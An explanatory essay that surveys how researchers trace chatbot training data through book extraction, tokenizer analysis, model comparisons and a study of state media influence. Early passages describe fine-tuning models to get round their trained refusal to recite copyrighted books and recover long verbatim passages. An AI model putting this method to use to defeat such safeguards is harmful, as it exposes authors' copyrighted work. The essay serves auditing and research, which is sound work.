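Developers train chatbots not to recite books, but this training may leave the memorized text in the weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fine-tuned the models on books by certain authors to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning and collected 100 outputs for each summary.

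The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some held-out books, including single verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led them to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors, including Margaret Atwood. The models can't have learned that text from Murakami's novels, so they must have learned it before fine-tuning.

The headline percentage is a much looser measure than near-verbatim recall. It is the share of a book's words that fall in a matching run of at least five words in any of the 100 outputs, after phrases already in the prompt are removed. Many five-word runs are ordinary English, and the score still averaged 11% when the researchers compared a book with outputs written for an unrelated book. For models fine-tuned on Murakami, the average across the other authors' books was 48.5%. More than three-quarters of those matched words were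 in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more.

Long runs of matching text are much harder to explain away. Runs of more than 50 words from a fine-tuned GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage on the same kind of prompts and never matched more than 26 words in a row.

The summaries kept the characters' names and the order of events, but how closely a summary resembled its source barely predicted how much text was reproduced, with all the correlations between −0.09 and 0.09. This makes it less likely that the summaries gave the text away.

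Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning simply made the models write more like novelists. To test this, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels or on machine-written stories, then tried to extract Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's. The machine-written stories raised the score only slightly and produced almost no long runs. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning a model on text from its pretraining, which almost certainly included Woolf, makes it better able to reproduce other text it learned at that stage.

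That explanation is plausible, but this control used only one test book, and machine-written stories differ from Woolf's novels in style as well as in being absent from pretraining. A comparison with new human-written fiction could separate the effect of style from that of pretraining. It remains uncertain why fine-tuning works, but this doesn't cast doubt on whether the models had memorized the text.

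### When extraction fails

Failing to extract a text doesn't show that it was absent from the training data. Pythia 12B trained on *Harry Potter* but reproduces almost none of it. Ahmed and colleagues extracted none of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel in Books3, from any of the four commercial models. They got the same result for their control novel from 2025, so their method couldn't distinguish a book the models hadn't trained on from one they had trained on but not memorized.

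A prompt may fail to elicit text that a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of lead-in, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Longer lead-ins didn't produce a similar increase for a novel published after the model was trained, so they were revealing memorized text rather than making any text easy to guess. The investigator needs a copy of the book to supply these lead-ins, and can't count the supplied words as evidence.

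Post-training can also hide memorized text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared the versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta released from before and after its chatbot training. The original version scored as high as 92% on their five-word measure. The chatbot version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, but fine-tuning it on Murakami raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. A chatbot's refusal to reproduce a text therefore doesn't show whether the model trained on it.

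When a filter blocks a chatbot's output, the notice can reveal more than a refusal would. The fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation, along with the title of a book and the position of the match. The notice suggests that the model had begun to reproduce the book, which is evidence about its training. The filter must also have access to the book's text in some form, but that alone doesn't show that Google trained on the book.

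A rough calculation shows how little a failed attempt to extract a book changes the odds that the model trained on it. Suppose a method succeeds on one in ten of the books a model trained on and never on any other book. If a book had a 50% chance of being in the training data, a failed attempt lowers that to 47%. Failure would be more informative for a book like *Harry Potter*, which several models of similar size are known to reproduce at length.

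### Many copies of one text

Extracting a passage from a model shows that some copy of it was in the training data, but not which copy. In the 200-book study, the seven largest models, from four developers, had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that appear all over the web, so a model could have learned them without training on the novel.

When a model reproduces long passages from less-quoted parts of a book, there are fewer places it could have got them. To find out whether web pages could explain their results, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues took the 50 longest runs from each book and used infini-gram to search two web-derived corpora totaling over eight trillion tokens. About 61% of the runs, and about 90% of those longer than 150 words, weren't in either corpus. But 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirate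 library. The researchers call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies.

A second search in the study, which ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, weakens that conclusion. Only about 13% of the runs longer than 150 words were still missing from the two corpora, so most of the long passages were on the web in slightly altered form. The missing 13% could have come from pirate libraries, but also from other web pages or from books that a developer bought and scanned. A book's popularity on the review site Goodreads also correlated strongly (0.70) with how much of it the models reproduced, which suggests that copies and quotations elsewhere contributed.

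To identify a particular copy, an investigator needs something that only that copy contains, such as a typing error or an editor's note. Even then, a later site may have copied that detail. The evidence is stronger if the model reproduces several such details from one edition and none from the others.

### Completing text that was deleted

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* shows how often a model can complete a passage that has no exact copy in its training data. The researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded which documents it continued exactly for the next 25. This yielded about 152,000 passages of 50 tokens each for the model with 1.6 billion weights. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the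 corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages. Many came from templates that websites reuse with small changes. One genealogy site, for example, has the same paragraph on thousands of surname pages, so deleting one page leaves the paragraph on all the others. The researchers searched the training data for a random selection of the passages the model could still complete and found near duplicates of every one.

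The researchers then tried stricter filters, which deleted any stretch of text that shared a short run of tokens with one of the passages. When the filter matched runs of five tokens, the share of passages that the new model could complete fell to about 1%. Those were mostly counting and other simple patterns.

These results are a problem for the usual definition of presence, which relies on n-grams. Under that definition, a text *x* is in the training data *D* if:

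at least one run of *n* tokens in *x* also occurs in some document in *D*

With *n* = 50, the deleted passages count as absent, although the corpus still contained versions with only a word or two changed. With *n* = 5, the definition catches nearly all of those versions but also much unrelated text. The five-token filter removed about 31% of the corpus, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. Values in between reduce one error but increase the other, and none matches what people ordinarily mean when they say a model trained on a text.

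A developer could also exploit the definition. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on many altered copies of a recent text, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. In one case, they replaced about half the words in each copy with random tokens. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to complete the original exactly, because different copies preserved different parts of it. Larger models generally did better, so today's chatbots may be even better at piecing together a text from fragments.

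An outsider's extraction and a developer's denial can therefore both be accurate. The developer may have searched its data for exact copies of an article and found none, while the model learned the wording from lightly edited reposts. To resolve the disagreement, the developer would have to say how it searched, including how long a matching passage had to be and whether it ignored capitals and punctuation. The surviving completions in the first experiment were only 25 tokens long and came from templates, quotations or patterns, so the experiment is not evidence that a model could produce thousands of words of a novel without having trained on most of that text in some form.

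## Comparing models, versions and languages

Extraction can show that a model memorized a text, but not that the text changed what the model says about anything else. Showing influence requires comparing a model that trained on the source with one that didn't. Ideally, a developer would train the same model twice, once with the source and once without. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial chatbot, so they look for a natural experiment. They find existing models that happen to differ in their exposure to the source, perhaps because one is older, and check whether their outputs differ too.

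### Subtracting a control phrase

Suppose an investigator gives two models the opening of a sentence many times and counts how often each completes it with a distinctive phrase from the source. The model that probably trained on the source does so 60% of the time, and the other 10%. The first model may simply be better at completing technical sentences, so the investigator also tests a control phrase that is equally specialized but doesn't come from the source.

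| | Target phrase | Control phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 60% | 30% |
| Unexposed model | 10% | 25% |
| Gap | 50 points | 5 points |

Subtracting one gap from the other gives a difference-in-differences estimate:

(60 − 10) − (30 − 25) = 45 percentage points

The estimate assumes that without the source, the two models would have differed by the same five points on the target phrase as on the control. Researchers can't test that assumption with these four numbers, but they can with more control phrases. A gap of 50 points stands out if the gaps on 20 other phrases all fall between −5 and 12, but not if several of them reach 40.

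Each percentage is based on 100 independent replies, so the 95% confidence interval for the 45-point difference runs from about 28 to 62 points. That interval covers only chance variation in the replies. Collecting thousands more would narrow it but would not show whether another pair of models would differ in the same way, so adding models to both sides of the comparison is better. The investigator should also use new prompts, because people tend to notice a phrase when a model happens to produce it unusually often.

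### What else can differ

A larger model can reproduce more of a text than a smaller one even when both were trained on it. Llama 3.1 70B and Pythia 12B both trained on Books3, but only the Llama model reproduces most of *Harry Potter*. An investigator who didn't know their training data could easily conclude that Pythia wasn't trained on the book.

Comparing two models can miss a source's influence if both trained on it. If both learned a claim from Common Crawl, they will repeat it about equally often, and the estimated influence will be near zero. Differences between an older and a newer model are also hard to trace to a single page, because a newer web crawl adds millions of pages at once and any of them could be responsible.

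Post-training can add or suppress a phrase, and a count of completions doesn't distinguish refusal from ignorance. For open-weight models, an investigator can avoid much of this problem by testing the version from before post-training, if the developer released it. Comparing successive versions can show roughly when a habit appeared, as with a verbal habit that spread across GPT-5 versions, but not which stage of training produced it.

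Chatbot apps add hidden instructions to the user's question. A developer's programming interface gives the investigator more control over these instructions, though the provider may still add some. Companies can update the model behind a product name without announcing it, so results from March and June may come from different models. Using a dated model version reduces this risk. Mixing the target and control prompts within each session ensures that an update between sessions doesn't affect only one set of prompts.

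Comparing languages within one model holds its size and weights constant. Researchers use this design to study traces of state media in Chinese and English answers, and a related comparison covers 37 countries. But the training text in two languages differs in far more than one source, and the model may be less fluent or more cautious in one language than in the other.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

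The best-known attempt to trace an odd phrase by comparing models concerns "vegetative electron microscopy", a laboratory technique that doesn't exist. According to Retraction Watch, a site that reports on flawed research, a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in a paper on wastewater in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, found it in several others, mostly by authors in Iran. He suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" appeared next to "electron microscopy" in the other column. Software that read straight across the page would join them.

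Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found the scanning error in two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also describe a second, apparently unrelated error. "Vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

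To find out which models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them snippets of the 1950s papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely route into the training data. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that they could make this link because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 names Common Crawl as a source.

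The completions are fairly good evidence that GPT-3's training data contained the phrase, since a model is otherwise unlikely to name a nonexistent technique so consistently. But the prompts came from papers about bacteria, where "vegetative" and "electron microscopy" are both ordinary terms. The evidence would be stronger with a control showing what the models write after similar passages that no scanner had garbled. The published screenshot shows gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a later model than the original GPT-3, so it doesn't document the completions that date the error to 2020.

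The inference from GPT-3 to Common Crawl is weaker. According to Wikipedia's article on GPT-3, filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the weighted training mix, and WebText2, a collection of web pages, made up another 22%. The rest included a collection of books called Books1. Any of these could have contained the phrase. GPT-3 also has more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, so GPT-2 could have been trained on the phrase without learning to reproduce it. BERT is a different kind of model, built to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. It would help to test whether GPT-2 can complete ordinary sentences from the same papers. If it can't, its failure on the nonsense phrase is weak evidence about its training data.

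The completions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 don't help identify the original source either, because people had already discussed the error online by the time those models were in training. The Spanish newspaper *El País* had mentioned it in 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* rightly describes contamination from Common Crawl as only a possibility.

Searching for the phrase in C4, a dataset built from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, would be a direct test. A match would show that the phrase was in Common Crawl before OpenAI released GPT-3. The matching page might also show whether the phrase came from the scan or from an Iranian paper. Finding no match would be less conclusive, because C4 leaves out much of the original crawl.

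### Dating a source by knowledge cutoff

The same reasoning can show when a claim entered a developer's training data. Suppose a false story about a bridge first appears in a local newspaper in March 2024. With web search off, the story never appears in replies from a model whose training data ends in October 2023, but it appears in 40 of 100 replies from the developer's next model, whose training data ends in June 2024. The second model probably learned it from something published between March and June.

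A model's knowledge cutoff is more useful for ruling out sources than for identifying them. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which accompanies its gpt-oss open-weight models, gives their cutoff as June 2024. A blog post first published in spring 2025 is therefore very unlikely to have been in the pretraining data, even though OpenAI didn't release the models until that August. If the models repeat the post's wording, both probably drew on an earlier text. It's also possible that the developer added the post during post-training, which can include examples written after the pretraining cutoff.

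An investigator can check an advertised cutoff by asking about events from successive months and seeing where the model's accuracy falls. The best questions are about results nobody could have predicted, such as the exact score of a match. Accuracy usually declines gradually, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, and the training data for a model trained soon afterwards includes only the first reports. If a model doesn't know about a story from the month before its cutoff, that is therefore weak evidence that the developer left the story out of the training data. Effective cutoffs also vary between sources, so questions for dating a local news story should come from local news.

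Page dates cause errors too, because a site may edit an old page without updating its date, or give an old article a new date when moving the article to another address.

### What a published tokenizer reveals

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, learns its vocabulary from its own corpus. Developers often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model's weights secret, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate costs. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the corpus into a new token. It might merge "t" and "h" first, then "th" and "e". The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often 100,000 to 200,000 tokens.

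#### Merge order and the mix of text

Hayase, Liu and colleagues showed in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that the order of a tokenizer's merges reveals the mix of text in its training corpus. GPT-4o's tokenizer merged a semicolon and a line break at step 52, so that must have been the most common pair at that point. Programmers often end lines with a semicolon, which suggests that the corpus contained a lot of code.

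An invented example shows how to turn this into a number. Let *a* be the share of code in the corpus, with ordinary prose making up the rest. These are the counts per 10,000 characters at two steps:

| | In code | In prose |
|---|---|---|
| Early step: pair the tokenizer merged | 12 | 0 |
| Early step: closest competitor | 3 | 6 |
| Later step: pair the tokenizer merged | 2 | 5 |
| Later step: closest competitor | 6 | 1 |

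The merged pair must have been at least as common as its competitor. At the early step, this means 12a ≥ 3a + 6(1 − a), so *a* is at least 40%. At the later step, 2a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 6a + (1 − a), so *a* is at most 50%. Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges, each of which beat many competitors. For every merged pair *m* and competitor *p*:

Σ (share of category i × count of m in i) ≥ Σ (share of category i × count of p in i)

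The investigator has only samples of each kind of text, so the counts are slightly off, and a program finds the shares that violate these conditions least. On tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. It was larger, about 1.3 points, for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because these kinds share most of their vocabulary. The samples also need to resemble the original text. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia samples to analyze tokenizers trained on general web text raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

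Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English text, compared with about 3% for GPT-3.5's. They also estimated that code made up 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5% for an early Claude tokenizer. Anthropic has not published the tokenizer for Claude 3.

These estimates describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first LLaMA model, but the estimate from the tokenizer was 23.1%. Developers also reuse tokenizers. OpenAI used GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and Meta copied the 100,000 merges in GPT-3.5's tokenizer for Llama 3 and added 27,744 of its own. OpenAI says that the gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one it used for GPT-4o. Most of a 2025 model's vocabulary can therefore reflect data that its developer or a competitor chose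 for an earlier model.

#### Rare tokens and individual websites

Merge order usually can't show whether one website was in the corpus, because a single site rarely changes the order much. Rare tokens are more useful for this. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name that became a token in OpenAI's tokenizers.

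Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain the signal with a simple threshold. A string *t* becomes a token if:

uses of t on other sites + uses of t on the tested site ≥ threshold

A site's uses of a word count toward the threshold for becoming a token only if the site was in the corpus. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 uses, and a nickname appears 100 times on one forum and 950 times in the rest of the corpus. The nickname becomes a token only if the corpus includes the forum. A common word would become a token either way, so its presence in the vocabulary is not evidence that the forum was included.

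The test trains comparison tokenizers on random halves of a pool of websites and counts how much of the tested site's text consists of tokens that rarely appear in their vocabularies. It then compares that figure with the one expected if the site was absent. On a benchmark of 4,133 websites from C4, the newer test did better overall than that of Tong and colleagues:

| Vocabulary size | AUC, 2025 test | AUC, 2026 test | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate, 2025 test | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate, 2026 test |
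|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 tokens | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 200,000 tokens | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

The benchmark avoids the date problem that undermined many tests on models because sites were assigned to its two groups at random. A classifier given only the words did little better than chance at telling the groups apart, with an AUC of 0.513. If 100 of an auditor's 1,000 websites were in the corpus, the newer test with the larger vocabulary would correctly flag about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900.

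Those error rates depend on the investigator knowing how the developer built the tokenizer and having text from the same general pool, and neither is certain for a commercial tokenizer. Larger sites are also easier to detect. At the larger vocabulary, the older test's AUC rose from 0.747 for sites with under 400 pages to 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200, so a large news site is a better candidate than a personal blog. Even a correct result shows only that the site was in the tokenizer's corpus, not that the model later trained on it.

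#### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, people noticed phrases from spam sites in its vocabulary. A news report quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* counted more than 90 among the 100 longest Chinese tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined all of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens longer than two characters in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Their experts classified 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, mostly with advertising for gambling or pornography. They found no such tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5 still used GPT-4o's vocabulary.

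The researchers asked each model to explain or repeat polluted and ordinary tokens, which allows a difference-in-differences calculation:

| Correct answers | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining ordinary tokens | 86.1% | 88.0% | +1.9 points |
| Explaining polluted tokens | 72.2% | 43.7% | −28.5 points |
| Repeating ordinary tokens | 100.0% | 96.0% | −4.0 points |
| Repeating polluted tokens | 100.0% | 54.2% | −45.8 points |

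After subtracting the change for ordinary tokens, the drop is 30.4 points in explaining and 41.8 points in repeating. The most likely reason is a difference in vocabulary, since GPT-4 Turbo receives a spam phrase as several familiar tokens, while GPT-4o receives it as a single token that it never learned to use properly.

Two explanations for why GPT-4o didn't learn these tokens have opposite implications for its training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes such "glitch tokens" to strings that are common in the tokenizer's training text but rare in the model's. That would suggest that OpenAI filtered out much of the spam before pretraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead assume that the spam remained in the pretraining data but was missing from later stages. In their examples, GPT-4o answered one spam phrase with others, which suggests that it was trained on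 at least some of them together. Neither explanation establishes how much spam the model was trained on.

The same researchers tried to estimate the amount from each token's ID, its position in the vocabulary. Later merges generally involve rarer strings, so frequency falls as the ID rises, roughly along a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales:

log(frequency) ≈ A + B × log(token ID), with B negative

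They fitted this relationship to open corpora and estimated that pages related to one adult film performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that figure. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, replaced the single line with several, because tokens with similar IDs can differ widely in frequency. On corpora with known contents, their average error was as low as 3% of a token's true frequency. It was about 15% when they fitted the lines to only one kind of text, such as web pages or code, and tested them on a mixture. They too note that a tokenizer's corpus may differ from the pretraining corpus, so the main uncertainty remains even with better estimates of token frequency.

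### When the source is another chatbot

A chatbot can also learn from another chatbot's writing. The web now contains a great deal of machine-written text, which a developer may include in training data by accident. A developer may also train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. According to Freethink, machine-written text can pass errors to newer models and make those errors harder to trace. If Claude repeats a nonsense phrase that GPT-3 also produced, it may have learned the phrase from the original page or from something GPT-3 wrote.

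The simplest evidence is a stylistic habit that two models share, such as a favorite phrase, a typical opening or a way of formatting lists. This is weak evidence, because both models may have learned the habit from the same web pages or from similar post-training examples. Similarly, a chatbot that calls itself ChatGPT may be repeating one of the many ChatGPT conversations that people have posted online.

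Difference-in-differences can also help when comparing versions. Suppose that between two versions, a chatbot's use of phrases typical of one rival rises by 20 percentage points, while its use of phrases typical of other rivals rises by 3. A general increase in machine-written text on the web should affect the phrases of all rivals, so the 17-point difference suggests a cause specific to the first rival. That cause could still be the rival's popularity, since people post more text from the most widely used chatbots.

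A statistical test can compare a suspect model's answers with a rival's on prompts that have many equally good replies, such as a request for the name of an imaginary village. If the two models give the same answer on 30% of prompts, the investigator needs to know how often unrelated models match the rival. Suppose 19 unrelated models all match it less often. The suspect then ranks first of 20, which would give a p-value of 0.05 if all 20 models were comparable. They seldom are, because models of similar age and size tend to resemble one another. Testing thousands of prompts doesn't solve this, since there are still only 19 models for comparison.

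The rival's developer could get a known false-positive rate by marking its chatbot's replies with secret word pairs, as publishers can do with their articles. But the suspect model might have learned the marked replies from public web pages, without its developer deliberately collecting them.

When models' weights are open, outsiders can compare them directly. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's, while the weights of two models trained separately from random starting points do not match closely. A close match is therefore strong evidence that one model derives from the other. But training a new model on a rival's answers doesn't copy the rival's weights, so the lack of a match doesn't rule out distillation. A shared tokenizer doesn't establish distillation. Llama 3's copied merges show that Meta reused a file OpenAI had published, not that it trained on ChatGPT's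 replies.

Companies that accuse others of distilling their models have evidence that outsiders lack. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but gave no details. A company's account records can show who requested millions of answers and when. To show that those answers were used to train a particular model, the company would also need evidence from the model itself or from the other developer's training records.

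## Tracing state media into chatbot answers

State media are news outlets that governments own or control. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues studied whether a government that controls its own press also affects what American chatbots write about that government. They ran six studies that combine corpus searches, extraction, further training and comparisons between languages. The suspected source is millions of articles, so influence here means that the chatbots' answers would differ if a developer had left all of those articles out of the training data.

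### Scripted news in an open corpus

The first study searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus with 189.5 million Chinese documents from web crawls. The researchers looked for text from two collections: news articles scripted by the Chinese state, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. Exact search would miss edited reprints, so they measured how many five-word runs two documents share. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data*, a page on the project's website, gives the measure as cosine similarity. If no run repeats within a document, this is:

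similarity = shared runs / √(runs in document A × runs in document B)

A document counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2, so two documents with 400 runs each would have to share 80 of them. An essay that quotes a long official statement to criticize it could also count as a match.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents. The share was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and reached 24% among those with keywords about the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee. Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of CulturaX that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio in a commercial model's data could be much lower, because developers often add Wikipedia separately.

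A search by web address finds much less state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb, a family of open web corpora, for the websites of known state outlets and found that those sites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The two projects used different corpora and different lists of state media, but reposting probably explains part of the gap, because a search by address misses official articles reprinted on blogs, which a search for wording would count.

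The first study is good evidence of presence, but only in CulturaX. A commercial developer could have filtered the same material out.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

To find out whether commercial models had trained on state media text, the researchers tested them on 20-word phrases. They used a statistical procedure to pick 1,000 phrases typical of state media and 1,000 typical of general Chinese web text, then gave each model the first half of a phrase to continue. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models completed from 3% to almost 10% of the state media phrases, which matched or exceeded their rates for the general phrases.

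The scoring was lenient. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the project's website, explains that the researchers counted the characters they would have to add, remove or replace to turn a completion into the true ending. They accepted the completion if the count was less than 40% of the ending's length, so seven wrong characters in a 20-character ending would pass.

Ten words are also far fewer than the substantial passage that memorization requires. Official slogans recur in thousands of articles, so a model can learn them without memorizing any one article. The general phrases also come from text the model probably trained on, so they don't show how often it would complete a phrase it had never seen. The second study is therefore moderate evidence that official wording was in the commercial models' training data, but weak evidence that the models memorized particular articles.

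### Further training on scripted news

In the third study, the researchers trained separate copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on scripted news, other state-controlled news, or general Chinese text from CulturaX. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, they chose Llama 2 because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They then asked each copy about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a baseline without the extra training.

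After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the baseline to Chinese prompts almost 80% of the time. An unchanged model would do so about 50% of the time. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy and referred to "people's democracy", a party concept.

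The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, but not by how much. A model that added one favorable adjective to most of its answers could score as high as one whose answers went from criticizing the Chinese government to praising it.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favorable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general web text. Part of the rise from 50% to 80% therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the effect specific to scripted news is the difference between its effect and that of general text. That difference may slightly understate the effect of state media, because general text also contains some state media. At CulturaX's rate, about 105 of 6,400 randomly chosen documents would match state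 media.

Of the six studies, only this one tests influence by changing the training data, and it found influence on Llama 2. The size of the effect could differ considerably in a commercial model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* urges caution because recently added documents affect a model more. The scripted articles were added last, without other text mixed in, whereas in a commercial training run they would be scattered among trillions of tokens in many languages. A model with more Chinese text in its training data would also have learned from competing accounts. But a large commercial corpus could contain millions of such articles instead of 6,400.

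### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. The fourth and fifth studies tested this prediction, first with the researchers' own political questions and then with questions from real users. Osmonbekov gives these results for the researchers' questions:

| Model | Share of comparisons in which the Chinese-prompted answer was more favorable |
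|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Google Translate put each pair of answers into one language. GPT-4o then compared the GPT models' answers, and Claude Opus compared Claude's. The translation could change an answer's tone, and the judging models could share the biases of the models they judged.

To check the model-based ratings, nine people rated pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each prompt had used. In 75.3% of the pairs about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt to be more favorable to Beijing. On topics unrelated to China, their choices were no different from chance. The human figure is close to the model judge's 72.6%, so bias in the model judge probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's result. The chance-level result on other topics also makes it less likely that GPT-3.5 is simply more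 positive about everything in Chinese.

These two studies are only indirect evidence that state media influences chatbot answers. Training on state media would produce the pattern they found, but so could other differences between the Chinese and English training text.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extends the comparison to 37 countries. The researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that most text in the language probably comes from there. They asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in that language, then compared the difference between the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the local-language answers favored the government compared with the English ones. For countries with a free press, the answers differed little between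 the two languages.

The result is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, and is no more direct as evidence of influence than the Chinese audits. Countries with a controlled press differ from the others in many ways, including how much their citizens dare to write online. Comparing Belarusian with Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, could help narrow down the cause. By Li and colleagues' figures, state-funded outlets supply 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb and 7.7% of the Nynorsk pages. Most of those Belarusian pages come from outlets under state control, while all the Nynorsk ones come from editorially independent broadcasters. If models favor the government in Belarusian but not in Nynorsk, the amount of state-funded news can't explain the difference.

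Caution about local laws could also explain some of the pattern. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten commercial models refused 34% of requests for political criticism aimed at countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of those aimed at freer countries. The requests came from Australia, where those laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the king in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. If models are more cautious in the local language than in English, they would seem to favor the government more in that language even if they had learned nothing from state media.

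### The results on newer models

The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had retired most of the models it covered by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the researchers repeated their audits on models that were current that spring. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and uses a panel of six models as judges. All nine gave more favorable answers about China in Chinese. The audits again found a link with press freedom, with a correlation of −0.89.

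DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had the smallest gap between languages in the results for China. Its Chinese answer was more favorable than its English one only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. Comparing languages can't detect a bias that is the same in both, so *Cross-Model Audit* also compares different models' answers in the same language. In that comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

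Refusals complicate the newer results. In the original studies, a refusal stayed in the comparison and usually lost to a real answer, but in the newer ones the researchers dropped any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the China audit's set and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%, so their results may leave out the most sensitive questions.

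Newer models also completed more of the 20-word phrases, both from state media and from general web text. This is poor evidence that developers have added more state media, because larger models memorize more text of every kind. The researchers also changed the test by telling the newer models to continue the text without comment.

### State media or Chinese text in general

A model could lean toward Beijing in Chinese because it learned from state media or from ordinary Chinese speakers, many of whom write favorably about their country of their own accord. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ruled out a simpler explanation, that models' answers change in any language other than English. They scored answers on disputes between China and the United States from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US). They also included a reversed version of each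 statement, so a model that agreed with everything would score zero. All 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. The average shift in Portuguese was 0.12 points.

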